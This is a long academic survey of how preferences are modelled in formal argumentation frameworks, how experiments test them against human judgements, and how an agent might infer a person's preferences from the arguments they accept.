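In a value-based framework, each audience ranks its values before the argument starts. Modgil and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, think this is often unrealistic, citing John Searle's view that people more often form their rankings through practical reasoning than start with them. People also dispute one another's preferences. Modgil (2009), in *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks*, therefore treats a preference as the conclusion of an argument that other arguments can attack.

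An *extended framework* is a triple (A, R, D), where A and R are the arguments and attacks as before, and D contains attacks on attacks. If an argument c claims that b is preferable to a, then c attacks a's attack on b. Two arguments that claim opposite preferences about the same pair must attack each other.

Modgil and Bench-Capon illustrate this with a conversation about the weather in London:

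1. One speaker argues that today will be dry because the BBC forecast sunshine (*dry*). The other argues that it will be wet because CNN forecast rain (*wet*). These attack each other, so there is a standoff.
2. The first speaker says that the BBC is more trustworthy than CNN (*trust*). This attacks the attack from *wet* on *dry*, so the only preferred extension is {*dry*, *trust*}.
3. The second speaker says that statistics show CNN to be more accurate (*record*). This attacks the attack from *dry* on *wet*. Since *trust* and *record* claim opposite preferences, they attack each other, and the standoff returns one level up. The preferred extensions are {*dry*, *trust*} and {*wet*, *record*}.
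4. The second speaker adds that statistics are a more rigorous basis for comparison than instinct (*method*). This attacks the attack from *trust* on *record*.

Nothing attacks *method*, so *record* defeats *trust*. Because *record* is accepted, the attack from *dry* on *wet* fails and the attack from *wet* on *dry* succeeds. The only preferred extension is {*wet*, *record*, *method*}, so the speakers should expect rain. The first speaker could still dispute *method*, for example by saying that the statistics are old. The formalism doesn't limit such replies, so the preferences are settled only as long as nobody objects.

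Whether an attack succeeds now depends on which arguments one accepts, so the definition of defence needs an extra condition. *Wet* defends itself by defeating *dry*, but *trust* disputes that defeat, so the accepted set must also defeat *trust*. It must then defeat any argument that disputes this second defeat, and so on. Here the chain ends with *record* defeating *trust*, since no argument disputes that defeat.

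Extended frameworks still use a form of deletion. If a attacks b and b does not attack back, an extension can contain both arguments as long as it also contains an argument for preferring b. Amgoud and Vesic therefore make the same objection to extended frameworks as to value-based ones.

### Turning value rankings into arguments

Modgil and Bench-Capon rebuild value-based frameworks in three levels. The bottom level contains the ordinary arguments. The middle level contains arguments that rank values, such as "life matters more than property" and its opposite. Opposing rankings attack each other, and each also attacks the bottom-level attacks that it would cause to fail. The top level contains an argument for a particular audience, which determines which ranking prevails. If the top level contains an argument for every possible audience, the objectively acceptable arguments are exactly the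 ordinary arguments that belong to every preferred extension, and the subjectively acceptable ones are those that belong to at least one.

People can then argue about the rankings, and they can also avoid committing to one. Take the ring in which a promotes life and b and c promote property. In an earlier dialogue game for value-based frameworks, a speaker defending a against c had to declare that life matters more, even though a is acceptable under both rankings. In Modgil and Bench-Capon's version, the speaker can try "life matters more", and the opponent must reply "property matters more". The speaker then withdraws the claim and uses b to defeat c. The opponent cannot use a to reject b, because a's attack on b fails if property matters more, as the opponent has just said. The speaker therefore wins without taking a position on the ranking.

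Modgil and Bench-Capon also show how to translate any such layered framework into an ordinary Dung framework. They replace each attack by a on b with a chain in which a attacks "a is not acceptable", which attacks "a defeats b", which attacks b. An argument for preferring b to a then attacks "a defeats b". The translation preserves which of the original arguments belong to some or all preferred extensions, so existing methods for Dung's frameworks can be used on the result.

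### Preferences over premises and rules

Many disputes about preferences concern only part of an argument. In an example Prakken (2025) gives in *Computational Argumentation*, two people disagree about whether a newspaper may report on a politician's illness. One appeals to a principle protecting private information, and the other to a principle allowing the press to publish anything of public significance. The first person then argues that privacy takes priority here because the illness is unlikely to affect the politician's work. This preference ranks the two principles, so applying it requires knowing which principle each argument uses.

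Structured argumentation provides this information. In the framework ASPIC+, which Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, develop further, an argument is a tree that leads from premises to a conclusion by rules. Some premises are certain and others are open to attack. A *strict* rule guarantees its conclusion if its premises are true, while a *defeasible* rule, such as "birds fly", allows exceptions. One argument can attack another in three ways:

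- It *undermines* the other by contradicting an uncertain premise.
- It *rebuts* the other by contradicting the conclusion of a defeasible rule.
- It *undercuts* the other by giving a reason not to apply a defeasible rule.

The philosopher John Pollock's example of undercutting is an object that looks red under a red light. The light removes the reason for thinking that the object is red, without showing that it has some other colour. Modgil and Prakken hold that an undercut should succeed regardless of preferences, because it already includes a preference for not drawing the inference. Undermining and rebutting attacks, however, generally fail if the part they attack is preferred to the attacking argument.

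*Lifting* then turns a ranking of rules or premises into a ranking of arguments. The *last-link* principle compares two arguments only by their last defeasible rules, or by their uncertain premises if neither uses a defeasible rule. The *weakest-link* principle compares them by all their defeasible rules and uncertain premises. In the simplest version of either comparison, one set of rules or premises is weaker than another if it contains a member that ranks below every member of the other.

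The last-link and weakest-link principles can disagree. In an exercise in Prakken's book, a doctor has injured a patient during an appendicitis operation, and the question is whether the operation was risky. One argument is that it was not, because appendicitis operations generally are not. The other is that it was, because a test indicates that the patient has bad circulation, and operations on such patients are risky. Suppose the facts are certain, and the rule about circulation ranks highest, the rule about appendicitis second and the rule about the test lowest. The last-link principle compares only the rules about circulation and appendicitis, so it favours "risky". The weakest-link principle also takes the rule about the test into account, so it favours "not risky". Prakken considers the last-link principle suitable for legal rules. The weakest-link principle seems more natural for a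 chain of evidence, since a conclusion is no more certain than the least certain step towards it.

### Preferences over assumptions

*ABA+* (Čyras and Toni, 2016) builds preferences into assumption-based argumentation, in which a reasoner has a set of assumptions and some rules. Each assumption has a *contrary*, a statement that conflicts with it. One set of assumptions attacks another if the reasoner can use the rules to derive, from the first set, the contrary of an assumption in the second. ABA+ adds a preference order over the assumptions. If an attack relies on any assumption ranked below the one it attacks, ABA+ reverses the attack, so the second set attacks the first.

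In their example, Zed wants to go out with both Alice and Bob. Alice is happy to go out with Bob, but Bob dislikes Alice. A rule says that choosing Bob leads to the contrary of choosing Alice. Without preferences, the only extension is {Bob}. If Zed prefers Alice, the attack is reversed and the only extension is {Alice}. Deleting the attack would have given {Alice, Bob}, even though Bob refuses to go out with Alice. Čyras and Toni prove that the conflict-free sets are the same with and without preferences, which rules out such results in general. A longer paper with the same title, *ABA+* (2016), notes that most other approaches discard attacks instead, and describes a lack of consensus about how to handle preferences.

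ABA+ has to compare a set of assumptions with a single assumption, although Čyras and Toni present it as working without any lifting to arguments. *Assumption-Based Approaches to Reasoning with Priorities* (Heyninck, Pardo and Straßer, 2017) studies three ways to make this comparison. Suppose x and y together attack z, x ranks below z, and no other pair is ranked. ABA+ reverses the attack because one member, x, ranks below z. A stricter comparison reverses it only if every lowest-ranked member is below z. Here y is also lowest-ranked but is not below z, so the attack succeeds. The three comparisons agree if the order ranks every pair. Heyninck and colleagues also give translations between systems that use reversal and systems that do not, and prove that the translations preserve the conclusions. Either kind of system can therefore reproduce the other's results, though the designer may have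 to write different rules and assumptions.

### The objection to ranking whole arguments

Prakken argues that abstract frameworks can use the wrong preference to resolve an attack. His example is in symbols, but a restaurant can illustrate the same point. In one argument, the restaurant is open because its website lists opening hours for tonight. In another, it is closed because the lights are off, so we should eat at home. Suppose we trust the inference from the website more than the one from the lights, and are surest of the rule that we should eat at home if the restaurant is closed. By the last-link principle, the argument for "open" is stronger than the argument for "closed" but weaker than the argument for "eat at home".

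"Open" attacks both of the other arguments, because "eat at home" depends on the restaurant being closed. If we rank whole arguments and apply deletion, "open" defeats "closed" but its attack on "eat at home" fails. We then accept both that the restaurant is open and that we should eat at home because it is closed. ASPIC+ avoids this by comparing "open" only with the part it contradicts, which is "closed" in both cases, so "open" defeats both arguments.

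Reversal does not fix the problem, because "eat at home" would then defeat "open", which would bring "closed" back. Our confidence in a rule about where to eat would then decide whether the restaurant is open. Retention gives the same answer as ASPIC+ here, but only because it ignores a preference that happens to be irrelevant. Labelling some attacks as independent of preferences would help with undercuts, but as Prakken points out, it would not show which part of an argument an attack targets.

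Modgil and Prakken make a similar reply to the violin example, where deleting the attack left both the expert's argument and the child's denial that Stradivari made the instrument accepted. The expert's argument that the violin is expensive contains a smaller argument that Stradivari made it. This smaller argument directly contradicts the child's denial, so the two attack each other, and the expert's wins. On this view, the problem arose because the framework left out the smaller argument. They also propose defining conflict-freeness by the original attacks, so that an extension could not contain both the expert's main argument and the child's denial even if the smaller argument were left out.

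### When three premises conflict together

Souhila Kaci proposed treating every conflict as mutual, which would remove the need to choose among the four rules. But this proposal fails for arguments built from logic, as Amgoud and Vesic argued with their three statements. They cite a result by Amgoud and Besnard that covers a wide class of logics. The result is that mutual attacks can break consistency whenever three or more premises are inconsistent together but every smaller subset of them is consistent.

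Human wishes often have this form. Suppose someone wants dinner to be cheap, quick and healthy, and the available dinners can satisfy any two wishes but not all three. No two wishes conflict, so the arguments for each single wish do not attack one another. The conflict appears only in arguments that combine two wishes, such as "quick and healthy, so not cheap". If all attacks are mutual, the three wishes defend one another, as the three statements did, and a preferred extension contains all three even though no available dinner satisfies them all.

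One-way attacks avoid this, but preferences can bring the problem back. Suppose cheapness matters most, the other two wishes matter equally, and an argument is only as strong as its weakest premise. The argument "quick and healthy, so not cheap" attacks the wish "cheap", but deletion drops that attack because the wish is stronger. The argument also attacks "cheap and quick, so not healthy" and "cheap and healthy, so not quick", because both use the premise "cheap". If we compare whole arguments, these attacks succeed, since all three arguments are equally strong. That removes every objection to the quick and healthy wishes, so one stable extension contains all three wishes and the conclusion "not cheap".

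ASPIC+ instead compares the attacker with the premise it attacks. That premise is always "cheap", so all the attacks fail. The preferred extensions then contain either "cheap" and "quick" or "cheap" and "healthy". Modgil and Prakken prove that extensions are consistent in general if the strict rules include these reversed versions of one another and the order over arguments meets some reasonable conditions, which both the last-link and weakest-link orders do.

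### The reply from the abstract side

Amgoud and Vesic agree that simply dropping attacks is wrong, but they do not conclude that preferences require structured arguments. Both of their solutions work with whole arguments. One reverses critical attacks before choosing among extensions, and the other builds preferences into the definition of an extension.

They test their definition of an extension on Gerhard Brewka's *preferred subtheories*, a method for handling inconsistent statements of different importance. It keeps as many of the most important statements as it can without inconsistency, then adds as many as it can from each lower level in turn. For the dinner, it also gives cheap and quick or cheap and healthy. Amgoud and Vesic prove that a version of their abstract framework reproduces Brewka's method, and Modgil and Prakken prove a corresponding result for a version of ASPIC+. So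 ranking whole arguments can give consistent results in this setting, although it gives inconsistent ones under deletion, which both value-based and extended frameworks use.

Prakken's restaurant problem is harder to address in an abstract framework, because the framework does not record that "eat at home" contains "closed". The problem arises only when parts of an argument can fail separately. An argument that recommends a single action, like those of Gao and Toni's soccer players, has no intermediate conclusion to reject. For such arguments, an abstract ranking is much safer, and the designer does not have to write out premises and rules for each one.

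## Do people weigh arguments as the frameworks predict?

The violin, television and restaurant cases are invented examples, chosen because the right answer seemed obvious. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, object that someone can often build another example with the same structure in which a different answer seems obvious, and they recommend testing people as well. Such experiments test whether people accept the arguments that a definition such as "grounded" or "preferred" selects and, separately, whether a person's ranking of values predicts which argument they find stronger.

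### Does a defended argument recover?

Rahwan and colleagues tested chains of three arguments in which B attacks A and C attacks B. In one chain, argument A is "Louis applied the brake and it was not faulty, so the car slowed down". Argument B is that the brake fluid was empty, so the brake was faulty. Argument C is that the car had just been serviced, so the fluid was not empty. Twenty people, approached in places such as offices and shopping malls in Dubai, read six chains in three stages: A alone, then A with B, then all three. At each stage they rated A's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true).

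All the standard definitions predict that people will accept A, reject it when B arrives, and accept it again when C arrives. The average ratings of A at these three stages were 5.9, 4.0 and 5.2. The fall and the recovery were both statistically significant, but so was the difference between the first and last ratings. Bezou-Vrakatseli replicated the findings in a 2021 master's thesis.

Rahwan and colleagues suggest that one stated objection prompts people to think of others, but there may be a simpler explanation in how people rated B. A separate group of 18 people rated B's conclusion 5.1 on its own and 4.1 after reading C. A rating of 4 means "as false as true", so C made people doubt B without making them reject it. An argument whose attacker is doubted but not rejected need not recover fully. A gradual semantics can represent this by giving each argument a numerical strength. For example,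 if an argument's strength is 1 divided by one plus the total strength of its attackers, A has strength 1 alone, 1/2 when B attacks it, and 2/3 once C attacks B.

A second study, with 47 people, tested the case in which an argument belongs to every preferred extension but not to the grounded one. That argument, A, is "Cody does not fly, so Cody cannot escape by flying". It is attacked by B, "Cody is a bird, so Cody flies". Two more arguments, that Cody is a rabbit and that Cody is a cat, attack both B and each other. One group read such problems and the other read simple chains. Confidence in A recovered in both groups, with no significant difference between them, whether or not people thought one of the rabbit and cat arguments was better. Rahwan and colleagues take this as evidence for preferred extensions over the grounded one, though with groups this small the study could have missed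 a modest difference.

People may also differ in which definition they follow. Cramer and Guillaume (2019) used larger frameworks in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*. Some participants used simple strategies that matched the grounded extension, while others used more demanding ones that matched CF2, a definition designed to handle odd-length rings of attacks. In *Enumerating Preferred Extensions*, Toniolo, Norman and Oren tested whether a conclusion seems more believable when more preferred extensions support it. Participants tended to agree with a probabilistic version of this idea.

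### Preferences in plain English

Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren (2014), in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, tested arguments about preferences. They wrote a short and a long text on each of four topics, and 161 people recruited online each read one text. In the short texts, two speakers contradict each other, and readers are given a reason to trust the second more. For example, a politician says that a region's citizens will be poorer after independence, and a financial expert presents a document showing that they will not. The long texts add an argument against the second speaker's case or against the reason for trusting them. In the long version of this example, a moderator mentions newer research that disputes the document.

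The formal system, an earlier one by Prakken and Sartor, predicts that readers of the short texts will side with the second speaker and that readers of the long texts will be unable to decide. The percentages giving each answer were:

| Topic | Short: first speaker | Short: second speaker | Short: cannot tell | Long: first speaker | Long: second speaker | Long: cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
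| Weather forecast | 5 | 50 | 45 | 16 | 21 | 63 |
| Political debate | 5 | 63 | 32 | 21 | 11 | 68 |
| Used car | 0 | 68 | 32 | 24 | 24 | 52 |
| Romance | 13 | 69 | 19 | 48 | 36 | 16 |

The predicted answer was the most common one for seven of the eight texts. The exception was the long romance text, where almost half of the readers sided with the first speaker. Cerutti and colleagues suggest that the topic's personal nature or the text's slightly different logical structure could explain this.

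The short romance text fits the prediction less well than the table suggests. Cerutti and colleagues also asked readers to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that the second speaker was more trustworthy. The median was 6.5 for the car text and only 2 for the romance text, although the two have the same formal structure. Most readers of the romance text therefore gave the predicted answer without accepting the preference that was supposed to lead to it. Background knowledge affected responses to the weather text too. Many readers who could not decide gave reasons specific to the topic, such as "All weather forecasts are notoriously inaccurate."

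### Following people through a dialogue

Different people read the short and long texts, so the experiment cannot show whether a new argument would change anyone's mind. Polberg and Hunter (*Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, 2017) instead followed the same people through a dialogue. They recruited 69 people online and collected 40 sets of answers to each of two dialogues about flu vaccines. After each of five stages, participants rated their agreement with every statement and said whether later statements were reasons for or against earlier ones.

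The first dialogue concerns hospital staff:

- A: Staff do not need flu shots.
- B: Staff are often exposed to flu, so shots would be good for them. B attacks A.
- C: The virus is only airborne, so a mask is enough. C attacks B.
- D: The virus also spreads by touch, so a mask is not enough. D attacks C.
- E: The vaccine gives people flu, and making healthy people sick is unreasonable. E attacks B.
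- F: The vaccine does not cause flu. F attacks E.

The first stage contains A and B, and each later stage adds one statement. In this graph, A is out at the first, third and fifth stages and in at the second and fourth, so a reader who followed the graph alone would change their mind about A four times. But 75% of participants disagreed with A at every stage and 17.5% agreed with it at every stage. The other three of the 40 did neither. Most participants probably already had views about vaccination, whereas Rahwan and colleagues' readers had no reason to care about Louis's brakes.

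Participants also disagreed about which arguments attacked which. Across the five stages, they called B a reason against A in 60.5% of answers, but a reason for A in 31.5%. No more than half of the participants identified all the intended attacks at any stage, and only 30% did at the last. Polberg and Hunter think the task may have confused some people. Even so, a system that uses its own graph to predict which arguments a person accepts may be wrong if that person sees different attacks.

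People also saw some statements as supporting others. When asked how E relates to C, 44% of participants called E a reason for C and 29% called it a reason against. Both statements argue against vaccinating staff, but E does not defend C in Dung's sense, because it does not attack D. Polberg and Hunter recommend *bipolar* frameworks, which have a support relation as well as attacks. They also recommend allowing degrees of belief, since most participants used at least four of the seven levels of agreement.

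The participants' answers still had some of the structure that Dung's definitions require. People generally avoided believing two statements they thought conflicted. They were less consistent about rejecting a statement only when they accepted an argument against it, often because they had reasons that were not in the dialogue.

### Values in the insulin case

*Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* (Bodanza and Freidin, 2023) reports the only experiments here that test value-based frameworks directly. Bodanza and Freidin gave Christie's version of the insulin case, with Hal renamed Martina, to 64 students in Argentina. The four arguments appeal to Martina's life (A), Carla's property (B), replacing the insulin (C) and being too poor to replace it (D).

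In Bench-Capon's analysis, every audience accepts A and D, and only people who rank property above life accept C. Among the students, 59% accepted A, 67% accepted C and 1% accepted D. The most common choice was A and C together (31%), and none of the students who chose it ranked property above life.

The error may lie in the graph rather than in the theory of values, so this result does not show that the students ignored their values. Bodanza and Freidin asked another 62 students whether the debate lacked an important argument. Nineteen added something, and 11 of those objected to D or said that Martina must replace the insulin. Some pointed out that Carla might need it herself. If we add that point as an argument that promotes life and attacks D, it defeats D under either ranking. C then survives, and every audience accepts A and C, which was the students' most common choice.

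The students also disagreed about which values the arguments promote. In the second experiment, 44% linked C to life alone, 21% to property alone and 27% to both. Bodanza and Freidin therefore also made predictions from each student's own account of the values and of which arguments defeat which. These are the percentages of correct predictions:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
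| Value-based framework | 69.6 | 69.4 |
| Dung's framework, without values | 66.4 | 68.5 |
| Values alone, without attacks | 71.9 | 62.9 |

Predictions from values alone were the most accurate in the first experiment and the least accurate in the second. Bodanza and Freidin suspect that the wording of the questions mattered, because the first group compared the two values directly and the second rated each from 1 to 10. None of these methods looks impressive next to simply predicting that every student accepts A and C and rejects B and D. If the percentages count each argument separately, as their size suggests, that rule would have been right about three-quarters of the time in both experiments. The rule benefits from hindsight, but it uses no information about the individual student.

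### When the attacked argument has the preferred value

Bodanza and Freidin's third experiment used a simpler case that bears on the choice between deletion and reversal. Argument A is that X should be convicted because the evidence shows X was responsible for the crime. Argument B is that the evidence was obtained illegally and so cannot be used. Of 56 students, 70% said B attacks A, and 18% said A attacks B. Most also agreed that A promotes evidence and B promotes legality.

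A value-based framework predicts that everyone accepts B, since nothing defeats it. People who rank evidence first should also accept A, because B's attack then fails. But 45% chose A alone, 27% chose B alone and 14% chose both.

Bodanza and Freidin looked more closely at the 27 students who linked the arguments to these values and ranked evidence at least as high as legality. Only six answered as the value-based framework predicts. Bodanza and Freidin report an 85% success rate for the other theory, in which the argument with the preferred value wins and the conflict remains. But this rate counts everyone who accepted at most one argument as a success. The theory as they state it also predicts that students who rank the values equally will choose B. When that prediction is included, the theory was right for 13 of the 27, or 48%.

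The choices of the students who ranked evidence first fit reversal well. Eight of them chose A alone, and only one accepted both arguments, which is the choice deletion predicts. Bodanza and Freidin suggest modelling the remaining conflict as a reversed attack. None of the four rules explains the choices of the students who ranked the values equally. No attack is critical when the values are equal, so B should win, but nine of these students chose A alone and five chose B alone.

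The wording of the question may have made deletion look worse than it is. The students had to say which argument they "would accept as the winner", and someone can think A wins while agreeing with B. The same problem affects the fourth experiment, in which 74 students judged chains of three arguments. Every audience should accept the last argument, but only about 39% of the students did. The percentages accepting each of the three arguments add up to little more than 100, so most students seem to have picked just one.

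### A standard for reasoning or a description of it

Bodanza and Freidin do not think their results refute value-based frameworks. A *normative* theory sets out how people should reason, and a *descriptive* one predicts how they do. People make mistakes in arithmetic, but that is no reason to change arithmetic. Similarly, if the law excludes illegally obtained evidence, a framework that excludes it is right even if most students would convict. Rahwan and colleagues go further and hope that experiments can validate a definition of acceptance as well as suggest improvements to it.

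The normative reply works when a system's task is to show people what follows from arguments and rankings they have already endorsed. Someone who sees that their ranking leads to an unwelcome conclusion can revise the ranking or add a missing argument. But the reply is a limited defence of any particular rule, because researchers often justify their rules by what seems reasonable in examples, and the experiments show that other people's judgements can differ.

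That reply does not work when a system has to predict what people will accept. For instance, Rahwan and colleagues advise a persuading agent not to raise an objection to its own argument, even one it can answer, because people's confidence in the argument does not fully recover. This advice depends entirely on how people react. Other methods may also predict better than argumentation. Bodanza and Freidin describe a study by Rosenfeld and Kraus of more than 1,000 people, in which machine learning predicted well which arguments people chose and a bipolar framework did not.

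An agent that infers what someone wants needs a descriptive model too. Civit, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation*, work on the hypothesis that a user's ranking of arguments can predict how strong each argument is before its attackers and supporters are taken into account. Whether this holds depends on the user, so we can't determine it from a theory of good reasoning.

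In the illegal-evidence case, an agent trying to infer a student's ranking of the values could find no answer or the wrong one. Suppose it sees that the student accepts only the argument for conviction. If it assumes deletion, no ranking fits, because B is acceptable under all of them. If it assumes reversal, it concludes that the student ranks evidence above legality. Of the 27 students, 17 chose only that argument, and this conclusion would be right for eight of them and wrong for the nine who ranked the values equally.

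Asking people directly for their ranking would avoid this inference, but the ranking they give may not apply to the next case. In the fourth experiment, each student judged two versions of the same chain of arguments, one starting with an argument for acquittal and the other with an argument for conviction. Fifteen of the 74 students changed the relative importance they gave to evidence and legality between versions, mostly in ways that favoured the accused.

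## Inferring preferences from the arguments a person accepts

The methods so far use an order over arguments or values to compute what someone should accept. The *inverse problem* is to find an order that would explain what a person accepts, as the agent had to do in the illegal-evidence case.

Zaninotto and colleagues study when an explanation exists. They take a finite graph in which each argument is labelled "in" if the person accepts it, "out" if they reject it, and "undecided" otherwise. For each of the four rules, they ask whether some preference order would produce defeats for which these labels form a complete labelling. The orders allow ties but must compare every two arguments within a connected part of the graph. The paper is theoretical and includes no tests on people or learning agents.

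### A single attack

Suppose a attacks b, b does not attack a, and a person accepts b and rejects a. Under reversal, ranking b above a explains this, because b then defeats a and nothing defeats b. Under the two-way rule, the same ranking makes a and b defeat each other, and b is accepted and a is rejected in one of the complete labellings.

Under deletion, no order explains the judgement. Nothing attacks a in the graph, and deletion cannot add a defeat, so a is always in. Retention leaves a one-way attack alone, so a is in and b is out whatever the person prefers. The table gives the orders that explain each of four possible judgements:

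| | Deletion | Reversal | Retention | Two-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a, rejects b | a ≻ b or a tie | a ≻ b or a tie | any | any |
| Accepts b, rejects a | none | b ≻ a | none | b ≻ a |
| Accepts both | b ≻ a | none | none | none |
| Undecided about both | none | none | none | b ≻ a |

An agent that sees someone accept b and reject a will therefore infer a preference for b if it assumes reversal or the two-way rule, but no preference if it assumes deletion or retention. The agent cannot tell from the judgement alone which rule the person follows.

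### Three conditions for reversal

Say that two arguments conflict if either attacks the other. Zaninotto and colleagues prove that, under reversal, some order explains a labelling exactly when three conditions hold:

1. Accepted arguments conflict only with rejected ones.
2. Every rejected argument conflicts with at least one accepted argument.
3. Among the undecided arguments and the attacks between them, every connected part contains a cycle.

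The first two conditions are necessary because reversal can change the direction of a conflict but cannot create or remove one. If two accepted arguments conflict, one defeats the other under any preference order, but an accepted argument cannot have an accepted defeater. If an accepted argument conflicts with an undecided one, either the accepted argument defeats the undecided one, which should then be rejected, or the undecided argument defeats the accepted one, which should then not be accepted. A rejected argument needs an accepted defeater, so it must already conflict with an accepted argument.

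The third condition takes more steps to show. An undecided argument must have an undecided defeater, since it would be out if any defeater were in, and in if all its defeaters were out. Because the graph is finite, moving repeatedly from an undecided argument to one of its undecided defeaters eventually leads back to an argument already visited, so the defeats contain a cycle. Under reversal, an argument never defeats one that ranks above it, so all the arguments in the cycle must rank equally. Reversal doesn't change attacks between equally ranked arguments, so the cycle was already in the original graph.

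This last step relies on the person ranking every pair of arguments. Suppose a attacks both b and c, and b attacks c. The person ranks c above a but has no view on how b compares with either. Reversal then changes only the attack from a on c, which creates a cycle in which all three arguments can be undecided, although the original graph has no cycle. Zaninotto and colleagues write that excluding unranked pairs has no practical effect on their results. It can have an effect for someone with preferential gaps, because the third condition would rule out a judgement explained by the person's preferences.

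To show that the conditions are sufficient, Zaninotto and colleagues construct an order:

1. Put all the rejected arguments at the bottom, tied with one another. Every conflict between a rejected argument and an accepted or undecided one now becomes a defeat of the rejected argument. By the second condition, each rejected argument has an accepted defeater. By the first, the accepted arguments have no defeaters left.
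2. In each connected part of the undecided arguments, choose a cycle and tie its members at the top. Each member still has the previous one as a defeater.
3. Rank the other undecided arguments in that part by their distance from the cycle, with nearer ones higher. Each of them then has a defeater one step nearer to the cycle.

The accepted arguments can rank anywhere above the rejected ones. Every undecided argument now has an undecided defeater and no accepted one, so the labelling is complete.

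Reversal can explain a great many judgements. If no argument attacks itself and the person leaves nothing undecided, only the first two conditions matter. They hold whenever the accepted arguments don't conflict with each other and every rejected argument conflicts with at least one accepted argument. In a three-argument ring, for example, a person could accept any one argument and reject the other two, and some preference order would explain it. Finding an order that explains a person's judgements is therefore weak evidence that the person was following the theory.

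### The other three rules

For the two-way rule, the first two conditions stay the same, but the third is weaker and only requires every undecided argument to conflict with an undecided argument. There doesn't need to be a cycle before preferences are applied, because a preference can turn a one-way attack into a mutual one.

Retention can explain only labellings that are already complete without preferences. The rule can only remove one direction of a mutual attack, and a labelling that is complete after such a removal stays complete when the attack is restored. For instance, if x is in and y is out, restoring the attack from y on x makes no difference, since an attacker that is out does not prevent x from being in.

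Deletion requires an algorithm, which first checks that every rejected argument has an accepted attacker in the original graph and then puts the rejected arguments at the bottom of the order. Among the remaining arguments, an accepted argument must not defeat or be defeated by any other, so whenever it attacks or is attacked, the target must rank strictly above the attacker. Each undecided argument must also have an undecided attacker that ranks at least as high.

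The algorithm first gives every argument the number 0, then raises an argument's number whenever one of these requirements fails. A higher number means a lower rank. The algorithm stops when all the requirements hold or when any number exceeds the total count of arguments. In the second case, no order works. For example, if someone accepts all three arguments in a ring of attacks, each would have to rank above its attacker, so the numbers would rise until one passed this limit.

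All four versions of the problem can be solved in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the graph's size. For deletion, the time grows at most with the cube of the number of arguments. The constructions for reversal and the two-way rule also produce an order in polynomial time.

In the driving example, a attacks b and b attacks c. Of the 27 ways to label the three arguments, retention can explain only the one that accepts a and c and rejects b. Reversal can also explain accepting b and rejecting a and c. The two-way rule can explain both of these and the labelling that leaves all three undecided. Deletion can explain accepting a and c and rejecting b, accepting a and b and rejecting c, or accepting all three.

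Zaninotto and colleagues prove that, in every graph, the only labelling that both reversal and deletion can explain is the one that needs no preferences. They prove the same for the two-way rule and deletion. So if only a preference can explain a judgement, an agent that assumes deletion and one that assumes reversal cannot both explain it. Observing many judgements could help to identify which rule a person uses, and Zaninotto and colleagues propose studying when people use each one.

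### Several orders for one judgement

In the dinner example, eating at home (h) and eating out (r) attack each other. If someone accepts h and rejects r, they may rank h above r or rank the two equally, and both explanations work under all four rules. A tie is possible because accepting h alone is one of the complete labellings when both attacks succeed. The agent can therefore rule out a preference for r, but it cannot tell whether the person prefers h or ranks them equally and had to pick one.

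Mahesar, Oren and Vasconcelos (2024), in *An Extension-based Approach for Computing and Verifying Preferences in Abstract Argumentation*, set a stricter requirement, that the accepted set be the only extension. This excludes the tie between h and r, but many orders can still remain. Their method lists them by looking at each attack between an accepted argument and a rejected one:

- If a rejected argument attacks an accepted one that no other accepted argument defends, the accepted one must rank higher.
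- If an accepted argument attacks a rejected one that does not attack back, the rejected one must not rank higher.
- If a rejected argument attacks an accepted one that another accepted argument defends, either can rank higher, or they can tie.

In their example, A and C attack B, C and D attack each other, and D attacks E. Someone accepts A, C and E. By these rules, C must rank above D, B must not rank above A or C, and E can have any rank relative to D. This gives 1 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sets of preferences.

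This list is still incomplete. One accepted argument is enough to defeat B, so B can rank above A or above C, but not above both. These cases bring the total to 24 under deletion. Under reversal the total is 40, because ranking E above D makes E defeat D, which leaves C acceptable even if C ties with D or ranks below it.

The number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of arguments. In tests on randomly generated graphs, listing them all became impractical beyond 12 arguments for grounded extensions and 16 for preferred and stable ones. Mahesar and colleagues also give a faster method that picks a permitted relation at random for each pair. It took at most a millisecond, but there is no reason to expect a random choice to match the person's preference.

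An earlier algorithm, from Mahesar's *Computing Argument Preferences and Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, returned a single set of preferences, in which every defended argument was preferred to its attacker. In the driving example, it would rank the argument for the coast road above the report of roadworks, although the driver accepts the coast road only because the roadworks have ended. The 2024 method does not commit to a preference between the two arguments.

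The same approach can work for the assumptions inside arguments. In *Preference Elicitation in Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Mahesar, Oren and Vasconcelos, 2020), Alice uses a journey planner and chooses the train over the plane, and the system infers that she prefers trains. The example has three assumptions, which are the train, the plane and an air-conditioned vehicle. The algorithm lists six sets of preferences meant to explain her choice, but it treats each pair of assumptions separately, and three of the sets are inconsistent. One ranks the train and the plane equally, yet puts air-conditioning below the train and above the plane. The three consistent sets all rank the train above the plane, so checking for consistency is enough to establish that Alice prefers the train.

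An agent may not need to pick a single preference order. *Learning Individual and Group Preferences in Abstract Argumentation* (Hung and Huynh, 2019) assumes that people who accept different arguments from the same graph have different hidden preferences. *Revealed preference in argumentation* (Hung and Huynh, 2021) represents all the orders compatible with the arguments a person accepts in a compact form, called a preference state, and uses it to predict what else the person must accept.

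In the five-argument example, suppose the agent assumes deletion and the grounded extension, and knows only that the person accepts C. Then C must rank above D, so the agent can predict that the person also rejects D and accepts E. They accept A as well, because it has no attackers. The agent cannot predict whether they accept B, because that depends on whether B ranks above both A and C. Hung and Huynh also infer the shared preferences of a group from many individual opinions, and apply their methods to public polls.

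### Choosing an order, allowing for slips and finding the graph

When a learning agent needs a single order, Zaninotto and colleagues suggest looking for the one with the fewest strict preferences, or one that fits what the agent already knows about the person. In the dinner example, the first criterion would always return a tie, so the agent would never learn that someone prefers to eat at home, however often they did so.

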